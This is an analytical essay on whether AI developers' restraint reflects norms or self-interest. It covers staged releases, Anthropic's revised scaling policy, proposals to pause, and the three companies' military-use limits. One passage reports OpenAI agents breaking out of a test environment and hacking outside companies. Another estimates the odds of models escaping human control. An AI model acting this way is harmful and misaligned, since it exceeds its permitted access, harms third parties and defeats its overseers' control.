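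The episode makes later restraint harder to interpret. At the start of September, OpenAI announced that it would soon release its Astra model widely but at first limit the model's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, as Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported. This might be a norm starting to spread from one company to its peers, as Finnemore and Sikkink describe. But fear of government action is a simpler explanation, because every developer had by then seen the government take a competitor's best product off the market, and OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares. That explanation would be less convincing if OpenAI kept the limits after the government had lost interest in them.

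### GPT-2 and the cryptographic methods

Developers were withholding models before there was much money in selling them. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that wrote fairly convincing text, but released only a small version because it feared misuse. MIT Technology Review reported that some researchers thought this was a smart precaution and others thought it was a publicity stunt. OpenAI then released larger versions in stages. By August it had spoken with five organisations that had replicated the model, VentureBeat reported, but it was still withholding the full version. OpenAI said then that it planned to release the full version within a few months, but that evidence of misuse could change the plan.

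OpenAI released the full version of GPT-2 in November. Other groups had released larger models by then, but OpenAI kept to its schedule so that other developers could learn from a complete example of a staged release. It did not quickly imitate its rivals, as the interest account predicts it would. This is only modest evidence for a professional norm, because OpenAI had no product based on GPT-2 and lost little by waiting. Its restraint lasted about nine months, compared with nine weeks for Anthropic's restriction on a much more valuable model.

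In a more recent case, developers withheld knowledge instead of a model. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first, consulted it about what to disclose, and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, report that the companies and the government coordinated their statements after a week of conflicting warnings had rattled markets. The two companies are restricting publication and access but are still looking for such weaknesses, which they think adversaries would find anyway.

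In July, by contrast, Anthropic had published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which describes attacks on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and on a shortened version of a widely used cipher. Neither attack endangered any system in use. Anthropic seems to publish when publication is harmless and hold back when it is not, as is customary in the security profession. But this policy also serves its interests. Publishing the December methods would have brought scientific fame and very little revenue, and it would have endangered the companies' own systems, which they are now hurrying to protect by the first half of 2027.

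The accounts would differ if a foreign laboratory claimed the same discovery without revealing how it worked. A company that cared mainly about being seen as first would be tempted to publish its proof immediately, while one that followed the custom would wait until the systems at risk were safe.

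## Pledges to pause: from unilateral to conditional

In 2023 Anthropic pledged to stop building more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. This was the strictest promise it had made. In February 2026, six weeks before it held back Mythos Preview, the company replaced the pledge with commitments that depend on what its rivals do. By November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was asking lawmakers to slow down the whole industry.

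### The pledge and its exceptions

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set out a series of AI Safety Levels, with stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. If Anthropic could not put the next level's safeguards in place in time, it would pause development and release until it could.

Even this version had an exception for an "extreme emergency", such as a malicious developer advancing so carelessly that it was about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic might then loosen its restrictions, but only in consultation with governments. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) traces the exception through later versions.

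The October 2024 version made the exception much wider. It applied if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk, even if the rival was neither a bad actor nor on the verge of causing a catastrophe. Anthropic might then lower its own safeguards, reasoning that its models would add little to the existing danger. Instead of consulting governments, it promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government for regulation.

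The exception was in a footnote, and the opening of the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Anthropic also changed what counted as adequate. On 14 May 2025 it stopped requiring its third level of security to prevent theft by sophisticated insiders, and eight days later it activated that level for a new model, Claude Opus 4. Anthropic explained that few employees could steal a model and that they added little to the risk. That is a reasonable argument, but given its timing, the change resembles the way Japanese governments kept the word "self-defence" and adjusted what it covered.

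Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, effective 24 February 2026, ended the pledge. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what other developers do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company kept its existing safeguards in the first group. It moved the most demanding measures, such as security strong enough to stop a foreign state from stealing a model, to the second, and wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

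Anthropic justified the change by describing a race in which a careful developer pauses and careless ones overtake it. The developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. But the policy says this situation "has not yet arisen" and only looks "likely enough that we want to prepare for it". Anthropic dropped the pledge because of what it expected its rivals to do, without ever using the exception it had written for that case.

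This makes the episode hard to explain with a simple version of either account. On the interest account, a rival's advance should trigger the reversal, but no rival had yet done what Anthropic feared. A realist can rightly reply that a sensible company withdraws a promise before keeping it puts the company at a disadvantage. But a company that took promises seriously would also withdraw one it did not expect to keep, rather than break it later.

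Meanwhile, Anthropic's own models had come close to the old policy's threshold of being able to do the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher. Crossing it would have obliged the company to develop a case explaining how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to be sure. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced the threshold with a higher one and dropped the obligation. So the old rules were about to become a burden for Anthropic even if its rivals did nothing.

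### The case for dropping it, and against

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, gave Anthropic's reasons in a blog post, which Williams and Freund summarise in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Besides the problem of careless rivals, Karnofsky emphasises how much effort the third level of security took, and says the highest standard of protection against states is not currently possible. He also thinks sufficient regulation is unlikely.

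Anthropic had another reason for changing its policy. Crossing a threshold could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause, so the old policy gave the company an incentive not to admit that it had crossed one. The February announcement about Opus 4.6 makes this easy to believe. But the incentive is a problem only if people at Anthropic might let it bias their judgement, which would not have been much of a worry if everyone there had fully internalised the norm behind the pledge.

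Williams and Freund of GovAI, a research institute in London, at first disliked the new policy but came to view it more positively. They compare three options Anthropic had. It could have kept the pledge and paused when required, which by its own reasoning would have let others overtake it. It could have kept the pledge and used the exception, which would have tempted it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the pledge openly. They prefer the last option because they think honesty about constraints is better than keeping commitments that nobody will honour.

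They also welcome what Anthropic offered in exchange. It now publishes a list of safety goals with dates and, every three to six months, a report on the overall risk from its models, including some it uses only internally. If the company justifies going ahead partly by arguing that other developers' models are dangerous anyway, its board and an independent trust must approve the report.

Critics mostly argue that a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic thought the danger was real, and might have moved governments to act. Admitting unacceptable risk in a report while releasing the model anyway will not have that effect. Some people also felt misled, because Anthropic had let them believe the pledge was firmer than its footnote allowed. Other companies that had modelled their policies on Anthropic's might now weaken their own without publishing anything in return. Williams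 and Freund share several of these worries, and add that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges whether it has met them.

They were less troubled than others by the loss of the pledge, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. If they are right, dropping the pledge in February removed very little actual restraint. We cannot check this, because Anthropic never reached the point where the pledge would have required it to pause.

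### What the new policy promises about rivals

The latest version of the policy appears to be 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026. None of the four revisions after February restored the pledge, though version 3.1 made explicit that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should. The competitor clauses are in Appendix A of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Two of them could require a delay, and both concern "highly capable" models, meaning models that could replace Anthropic's research staff or roughly double the pace of AI progress.

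- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and release until it has one, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, Anthropic will match or exceed their safeguards, and will delay until it can.
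- If one competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

The appendix has no commitment for a close race against a careless rival, the situation that led Anthropic to rewrite the policy. It also requires good evidence about what other companies are doing in secret, and Anthropic admits it will often not have enough. A company that wanted to keep going could nearly always say the evidence was unclear. The appendix still allows a pause in such a case, and Anthropic says it would strongly consider one.

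These clauses may already matter. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on its expected future models and overall rate of progress rather than its current models. That partly meets the first condition for pausing as the leader. But Amodei wrote later that month that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic would struggle to show that no competitor was close.

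### Three other clauses

Williams, Dreksler and colleagues found in October 2025 that at least six of the thirteen published safety frameworks weighed a model's risk against competitors' models, explicitly or by implication. Besides Anthropic's, these were the frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, though the evidence for the last two is thin. Amazon, for example, considers only whether a model helps attackers more than "publicly available research or existing tools", which might or might not include other companies' models.

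OpenAI's clause, added in April 2025, has the most conditions. If another developer releases a highly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own. But it must first confirm rigorously that this has happened, judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the other developer's.

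Google DeepMind's framework is vaguer. In February 2025 the company said that its adoption of some safeguards might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It removed that sentence in September, but still argued that some safeguards have much less social value unless everyone uses them. The framework also allows it to relax security for a model that is only slightly more capable than public models with weaker security. These terms leave the company free to decide either way, so an observer would find it hard to say that it had broken its pledge.

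Meta's definition of critical risk takes competitors' models into account. A model reaches the critical threshold only if a catastrophe would not happen without "this particular model". Once any competitor has released a model that could do the same harm, Meta's model is no longer essential to that harm and may fall below the threshold. Meta would not need to lower a safeguard or announce an exception, because the risk would no longer be critical under its own definition.

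### How one defector could lower everyone's safeguards

A single careless release could keep other developers' safeguards weak even after the company responsible reformed. Suppose that five developers each block 99% of dangerous requests, and a sixth releases an equally capable model that blocks half. Each of the five can reason that criminals will use the sixth model, so its own safeguards protect nobody. If all five had OpenAI's clause and judged its conditions met, each could lower its rate to a little over 50%. If the sixth company then tightened its safeguards, the other five would still be near 50%, and each could point to the other four as a reason to stay there.

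Williams, Dreksler and colleagues show that the reasoning fails at several points. Criminals may not know which model is the most dangerous, or may find switching inconvenient. They may also achieve more with two models than with either one alone. And the reasoning hardly applies to accidents. If each of six models has an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one will escape is about 5.9%, so the sixth model adds nearly as much danger as the first.

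Companies also have to judge their rivals from outside, so they may believe a competitor's boasts about its model and overlook some of its safeguards. Both mistakes make relaxing their own precautions look more reasonable. Even without a dramatic defection, small increases in risk could add up. Ten increases of 5% each, all tolerable individually, would compound to 63%.

As realists would predict, companies use these clauses to give advance notice that their restraint may end if a rival gains by ignoring it. But the conditions attached to the clauses are hard to explain by interest alone. A company that cared only about competition would have no need to promise to stay safer than the rival it was copying, unless it was worried about lawsuits or its reputation, which are both real concerns. A developer that identifies a danger, guards against it and then removes the safeguard because a competitor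 did may struggle to argue in court that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

Amodei thinks imitation can also raise standards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them. He writes that those companies almost always become much more interested in a practice once a few candidates have cited it. A norm could plausibly spread this way, because following it helps companies recruit. But this works best for practices that require little sacrifice, and a long pause would require the most.

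### Asking everyone to slow down

In June 2026, Anthropic said that it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. In July, employees at several AI developers took up the idea in a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The statement said that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (quoted in Fortune, 2026) and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. By 28 July it had 1,134 signatures, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI and 191 from Google. The signatories included Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division.

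OpenAI's Sam Altman also supported the idea. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI had helped shape the statement's wording. That month, some of OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause training. So a developer could stop by itself, at least for a while, after a sufficiently alarming failure of its own.

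Amodei went further in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a swarm of agents like OpenAI's, but more capable, could soon do catastrophic damage. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers. He now believed that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

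He proposed three steps. The first was to give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, and Anthropic committed to it at once. The second was for developers in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and the third was to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Axios reported in December that Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had backed the September call.

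In the November essay, Amodei turned the plan into an outline for legislation. He wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside every frontier developer, and government power to block training or release if the risk to the public is unacceptable. He also wants a waiting period, of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a developer may use a significantly more capable model to help build later ones. This would slow the loop in which each model speeds up work on its successor. He still considers a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

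David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning a company's use of regulation to protect itself from competition. The Washington Examiner made a similar charge in the full headline of *Anthropic Armageddon*, that Amodei's fears "conveniently crush his competition". Other critics think the plan asks for too little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that a 60- to 90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and an agreement with China.

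### Why the companies cannot simply agree

Even if the leading developers all want a slower pace, American antitrust law is an obstacle to a joint agreement. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that the Sherman Act forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most such agreements but condemn some kinds outright, such as agreements between competitors to limit output. A joint pause is, on its face, an agreement between competitors not to develop or sell products.

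Safety may not be a valid defence under antitrust law. An engineers' association once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. A judge might treat catastrophic risks from AI differently, but a company would have to risk years of litigation and triple damages to find out.

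Stronger agreements carry more legal risk. A developer that pauses on its own is legally safe because it has agreed to nothing. Separate contracts between each developer and a common auditor, who would test models and order pauses, would be easier to defend than a formal pact but could still be challenged. A formal pact in which companies commit to stop, notify one another, submit to checks and punish cheating would carry the most risk, even though these features would let each company trust the others.

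A statute requiring a pause would solve most of this problem, because developers who stop to comply with a law are not conspiring. Amodei therefore has a good reason to approach lawmakers before he approaches his rivals, whatever his motives are. But a developer that doesn't want to pause also has a good excuse, since it can say it would gladly stop if the law allowed an agreement.

### Two games that look alike

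Axios described the developers as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does best by racing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both stopped. Anthropic's June statement instead describes an assurance game, in which a developer prefers to stop as long as its rival stops too. The table uses invented numbers to rank the outcomes for one developer from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). Its rival faces the same payoffs.

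| What happens | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 3 | 4 |
| The developer races and its rival pauses | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| The developer pauses and its rival races | 1 | 1 |

The two games differ only in the order of the top two outcomes, but they need different remedies. In the prisoner's dilemma, proof that the rival has stopped doesn't help, because the developer would then race and get 4 points instead of 3. Racing has to carry a penalty, and a fine worth more than 1 point would make pausing the better choice whatever the rival did.

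In the assurance game, a developer does better by pausing if it has proof that its rival will pause too. If it thinks the rival will pause with probability p, pausing is worth 4p + (1 − p) on average and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), so pausing is better when p is above one half. With several rivals, one defector may be enough to spoil a pause. If each of seven rivals would independently stop with 90% probability, the chance that all of them stop is only about 48%, so the developer should race. Evaluators inside each company would help by raising that 90%.

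A norm can turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. Suppose a developer would mind overtaking a rival that had kept its word, and that this normative cost (N in the earlier model) is 2 points. The value of racing against a rival that has paused then falls from 4 to 2, which is less than the 3 from pausing together, so the developer would pause if its rival did. If it minded racing under any circumstances, the value of both racing would also fall, from 2 to 0, and it would pause even if its rival raced. The 2023 pledge suggested this unconditional norm. The 2026 policy fits a norm that holds only among people who share it, but it also fits no norm at all.

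### A norm that needs assurance, or an interest in binding rivals?

Anthropic's statement that it would stop if others did is weak evidence of its preferences. A developer in a prisoner's dilemma would say the same, since it gains whenever a rival stops. Support for a law that binds everyone is not much better evidence, because even a purely selfish developer in that position would rather everyone paused than everyone raced.

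The charge of regulatory capture goes further than that kind of selfishness, because it implies that Anthropic wants rules that would hold back its rivals more than itself, so that it could collect the 4. We can test this by asking whom each rule would hurt most. Tests and audits cost money, and a large company can afford them more easily than a small one. But the waiting period would do the most harm to whichever company has the best model and is using it to build the next. METR, an independent evaluator, estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping. A company planning to leave its rivals behind would be unlikely to propose a waiting period unless it expected them to overtake it soon.

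Anthropic's decision to open itself to inspection is better evidence for a norm that needs assurance. It invited evaluators to have employee-like access before any law required it and without waiting for competitors, which a developer that meant to cheat would not want to do. The access also helps Anthropic commercially by reassuring customers and regulators. But it would make it easier for a rival to decide to stop, which a developer in an assurance game should want.

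Anthropic has adopted a more modest waiting period for itself, as an experiment. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research on improving later ones. That is less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei wants the law to impose. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had compared the September plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. He now thinks that 85 would have been more accurate. Lifland is more generous and estimates that the rule, if Anthropic kept it up, would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks. We would expect a developer that is willing to give up something, but not its competitive position, to adopt a short wait alone and support a long one for everybody.

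Anthropic also delayed a model without waiting for anyone else. Amodei announced on 30 November that the company had postponed pretraining its next model from November until at least January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no particular incident prompted the decision. CNN's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) instead describes a pause in releases. Anthropic wanted time to secure the model against theft and to improve its alignment, or how well its behaviour matches human intentions and values. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company was also moving more than 100 people from the teams that build its models to safety work, on top of the dozens it had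 already moved.

The six-week delay is close to what Anthropic's old pledge had promised and its new policy declined to promise. The company had argued that pausing alone could make the world less safe, and then it paused alone. The argument and the pause are compatible if the delay is shorter than Anthropic's lead, or too short to lose much ground. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" when competitors are a few months apart at most. Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime, and in Lifland's model the delay puts off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Amodei is considering how much ground Anthropic might lose, while Lifland is estimating how much time everyone else gains. But if research carries on almost as before,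 Anthropic probably loses less than six weeks of progress.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. This suggests that investors did not think the company was giving up a large part of its lead, but the rise is hard to interpret because rumours that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption had been circulating all weekend.

Anthropic could afford the delay more easily than it could have a month earlier, because it had sold shares to the public for the first time on 19 November, raising $81 billion. Miyashita found that the Japanese public became more attached to restraint once it felt secure, and a company with that much new money can likewise be patient for a while. But its new public shareholders may be less patient if a competitor releases a better model while Anthropic is still waiting.

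## Limits on military use: three companies compared

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have each ruled out some military uses of their AI. Google promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons, and dropped the promise in February 2025. OpenAI's rules prohibited "military and warfare" uses until January 2024. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. It has kept both limits even though the US government punished it. The three companies recruit from the same pool of engineers and sell to the same government, so they are easier to compare with each other than with Japan.

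### Google drops its weapons pledge

Google was helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. Thousands of Google employees signed a petition against the work in April 2018, and dozens resigned the following month, as Kelleher reported in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (2018). Google decided not to renew the contract, and in June it published a set of principles.

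Google's *AI Principles* listed four kinds of AI that the company would not design or deploy: technologies likely to cause overall harm, weapons, surveillance that violates international norms, and anything that violates international law and human rights. Google could still build a technology of the first kind if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. The ban on weapons had no such exception, but it covered only technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to hurt people. The pledge might not have ruled out the project that provoked it, because Google could have argued that software for sorting drone footage had a different principal purpose.

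The pledge probably cost Google little. In October 2018 the company withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years. It said the work might conflict with its principles, but also that it lacked some of the required certifications. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of about $137 billion that year, so the contract would have added less than 1% to its annual revenue.

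Google also had a commercial reason to leave Maven. Peter Asaro of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a campaign group, welcomed the withdrawal because it might slow an arms race. He also told AP (2018) that leaving was fundamental to Google's business, which depends on people trusting the company with their data.

In February 2025 Google removed the whole list. In its new principles, it promises human oversight, due diligence and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. James Manyika, a senior vice president, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wrote in a blog post that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together to support national security. They did not mention the weapons pledge, so Google abandoned it without saying so. Some employees posted mocking memes on an internal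 message board, and the Alphabet Workers Union complained that Google had not consulted the staff, but the protest was far smaller than in 2018.

### OpenAI narrows its ban

OpenAI removed the words "military and warfare" from its list of prohibited uses on 10 January 2024, and the news site The Intercept noticed two days later. The new policy still forbade customers to use OpenAI's tools to harm people or develop weapons. OpenAI said it wanted clearer rules, and that some national security work fitted its mission. It was already developing cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Nobody outside OpenAI knows what business, if any, it had turned down because of the old ban.

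Under the narrower rule, OpenAI soon took on substantial military work. In December 2024 it agreed to help Anduril, a weapons maker, improve systems that defend against drones, and it described the work as protecting soldiers. In June 2025 the Pentagon awarded OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million.

OpenAI made another deal with the Pentagon in February 2026, hours after the government punished Anthropic, as Huamani reported in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). OpenAI said the agreement excluded mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, nearly the same limits Anthropic had insisted on. But OpenAI had accepted use for all lawful purposes and relied heavily on existing law and Pentagon policy to define the limits. Critics objected that a later government could change that policy. Within days, Sam Altman conceded that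 the deal had looked opportunistic, and the company added more explicit wording on surveillance. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned over the agreement.

### Anthropic keeps two limits

Anthropic had given up most of its restrictions on military work before the dispute. In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon asked the company to drop all remaining limits and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. By January 2026, the Pentagon could use Anthropic's model, Claude, to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, among other things, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

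On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave Dario Amodei three days to agree to supply Claude without the limits. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would either declare Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which would shut it out of defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to comply. Two days later Amodei refused in his *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He pointed out that the two threats were contradictory, because Hegseth would be labelling Anthropic a danger to national security while treating Claude as essential to it.

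On the afternoon of 27 February, before the deadline passed, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then declared the company a supply chain risk and barred all military contractors from doing any business with it. The contractor ban seriously threatened Anthropic because Amazon, which supplies much of Anthropic's computing, also works for the military. Anthropic replied that no "intimidation or punishment" would change its position.

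The Pentagon also had a practical argument. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, wrote that Anthropic might alter or disable its model during a military operation. He said Anthropic had proposed in December that officials call the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of its limits. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), citing media reports in the court record, identifies that operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January.

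An army can reasonably not want to telephone a supplier in the middle of an operation. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, similarly argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a company may decline government business, but that a vendor that reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty for the armed forces. That is a good reason to choose another supplier, which Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon do, but a much weaker reason to forbid contractors to buy Claude for work unrelated to the military.

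Anthropic also had less control than Michael feared. The limits existed only in its contracts. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, and could not change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had it.

### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had acted under two different laws, so Anthropic had to bring two cases. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled against the government on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for criticising it in public. The law at issue in her court concerned sabotage by an adversary, and she saw no evidence that Anthropic would sabotage anything. Her ruling leaves the Pentagon free to stop buying from Anthropic.

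On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled two to one against Anthropic and upheld the other designation. It relied on a 2018 law that defines risk more broadly and does not require a bad motive. The majority accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble, but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". In the majority's view, the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions about AI. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought the law covered deception and subversion, not a contractor's open enforcement of its own terms.

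On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The petition was still pending on 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them, but the California ruling blocks the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. Anthropic has not dropped either limit.

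### What the limits cost

| | Google | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | No AI for weapons or abusive surveillance | No "military and warfare" uses | No mass surveillance of Americans, no fully autonomous weapons |
| Known cost | Small | Unknown | Loss of Pentagon business, and a threat to much more |
| Defenders inside | Thousands of staff in 2018, far fewer in 2025 | None publicly in 2024; one senior resignation in 2026 | Its chief executive |
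| Defenders outside | Arms-control campaigners | A few AI policy researchers | Staff at rivals, retired officers, former judges, trade and civil-liberties groups |
| What changed beforehand | A new president; rivals' defence deals | New work with the Pentagon's research agency | The Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use", then its threats |
| Result | Repudiated without an announcement | Replaced by narrower wording | Kept, after Anthropic had dropped most other limits |

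Costly compliance is the test that most clearly suggests Anthropic was following a norm rather than a calculation. In July 2025 it won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. In the California case, it estimated that the government's measures could cut its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients by 50–100%, and its total 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competing model for its work for the Food and Drug Administration.

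Anthropic prepared the estimate for its lawsuit, so it had reason to make the damage look large, but the government offered no evidence against the estimate. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation and described a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Judge Lin's March order also prevented much of the damage, but not all of it. In June the Pentagon said that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic warned investors in its share-sale filing that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends (Nolan, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026), but investors still bought its shares in November.

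This test depends more on what Anthropic expected when it refused than on the later losses. Hegseth had told Amodei what he would do, so the company knew that it was taking a large risk. It may have doubted that the government would carry out threats that contradicted each other, or expected to win in court. Those possibilities explain the refusal on 26 February better than they explain what happened afterwards. Negotiations continued after the punishment, and on 4 March Michael sent Amodei new contract language, saying they were "very close". If Anthropic had been bluffing, it could have given way then. However, the court record does not establish what that draft would have required, so we cannot say how small a concession Anthropic declined to make.

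Judge Lin's ruling complicates the test. If she is right, the government punished Anthropic mainly for arguing in public. The limits had been in its contracts for two years, during which officials praised the company and gave it high security clearances. A company that cared only about the limits might have refused quietly and left, with much less harm to itself. Anthropic may have gone public to get credit for refusing, or to get other companies and voters to take up the cause. But it did not start all of the publicity, since news reports had been quoting Hegseth and unnamed officials for weeks. Scientific American quotes one who promised to make Anthropic "pay a price".

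### Reasons that can expire

Amodei gave different kinds of reasons for the two limits. He called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values and argued that it is legal only because the law has not caught up with AI. For example, the government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. This is a moral objection, and better technology would make it stronger. It is also narrow, since Amodei supports using AI for lawful foreign intelligence.

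Amodei's objection to fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human, was mostly practical. He thought they might prove critical for national defence, but that current models were not reliable enough and proper oversight did not yet exist. He offered to work with the Pentagon to improve their reliability. Anthropic could therefore drop this limit once the technology was reliable and proper oversight existed, without contradicting anything Amodei said. An antimilitarist norm of the kind Berger describes would not weaken because the weapons had improved.

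The dispute also gives outsiders an unusual view of what a company said in private, because the emails between Amodei and Michael became evidence. In December and January, Amodei gave the Pentagon the same two objections that he later gave the public. This counts against the idea that Anthropic invented its principles for the public, though he was writing to a customer, not a colleague. An angrier memo to staff, which leaked in March, is consistent with the emails. Amodei dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater" and wrote that the government disliked Anthropic partly because the company had held to its limits with integrity. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), he apologised for the memo's tone and said it did not reflect his considered views. He also had a reason to write such a memo whether or not he believed it, if he wanted to keep idealistic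 engineers.

OpenAI's reasons are harder to accept. It said the 2024 change was partly meant to make the policy clearer, but the ban on "military and warfare" was already clear. Its other reason, that the old wording prevented useful work such as cybersecurity, is more convincing. That would have justified an exception for defensive work, and the policy's remaining ban on weapons was at first close to such an exception. Google's explanation, that democracies should cooperate on national security, does not show why it needed to drop its ban on weapons, since it had always been free to do other military work.

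### A realist reading of the limit that held

A realist can say that Anthropic's limits were good business. The company sells itself as the careful developer, and yielding to a public ultimatum would have damaged that reputation with customers and recruits. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in support of Anthropic, which suggests that the refusal appealed to the people it wants to hire. On the weekend after the refusal, Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's US App Store. The limits also offered some legal protection. If the Pentagon used Claude in an autonomous weapon that killed the wrong people, Anthropic could show that its contract had forbidden that use.

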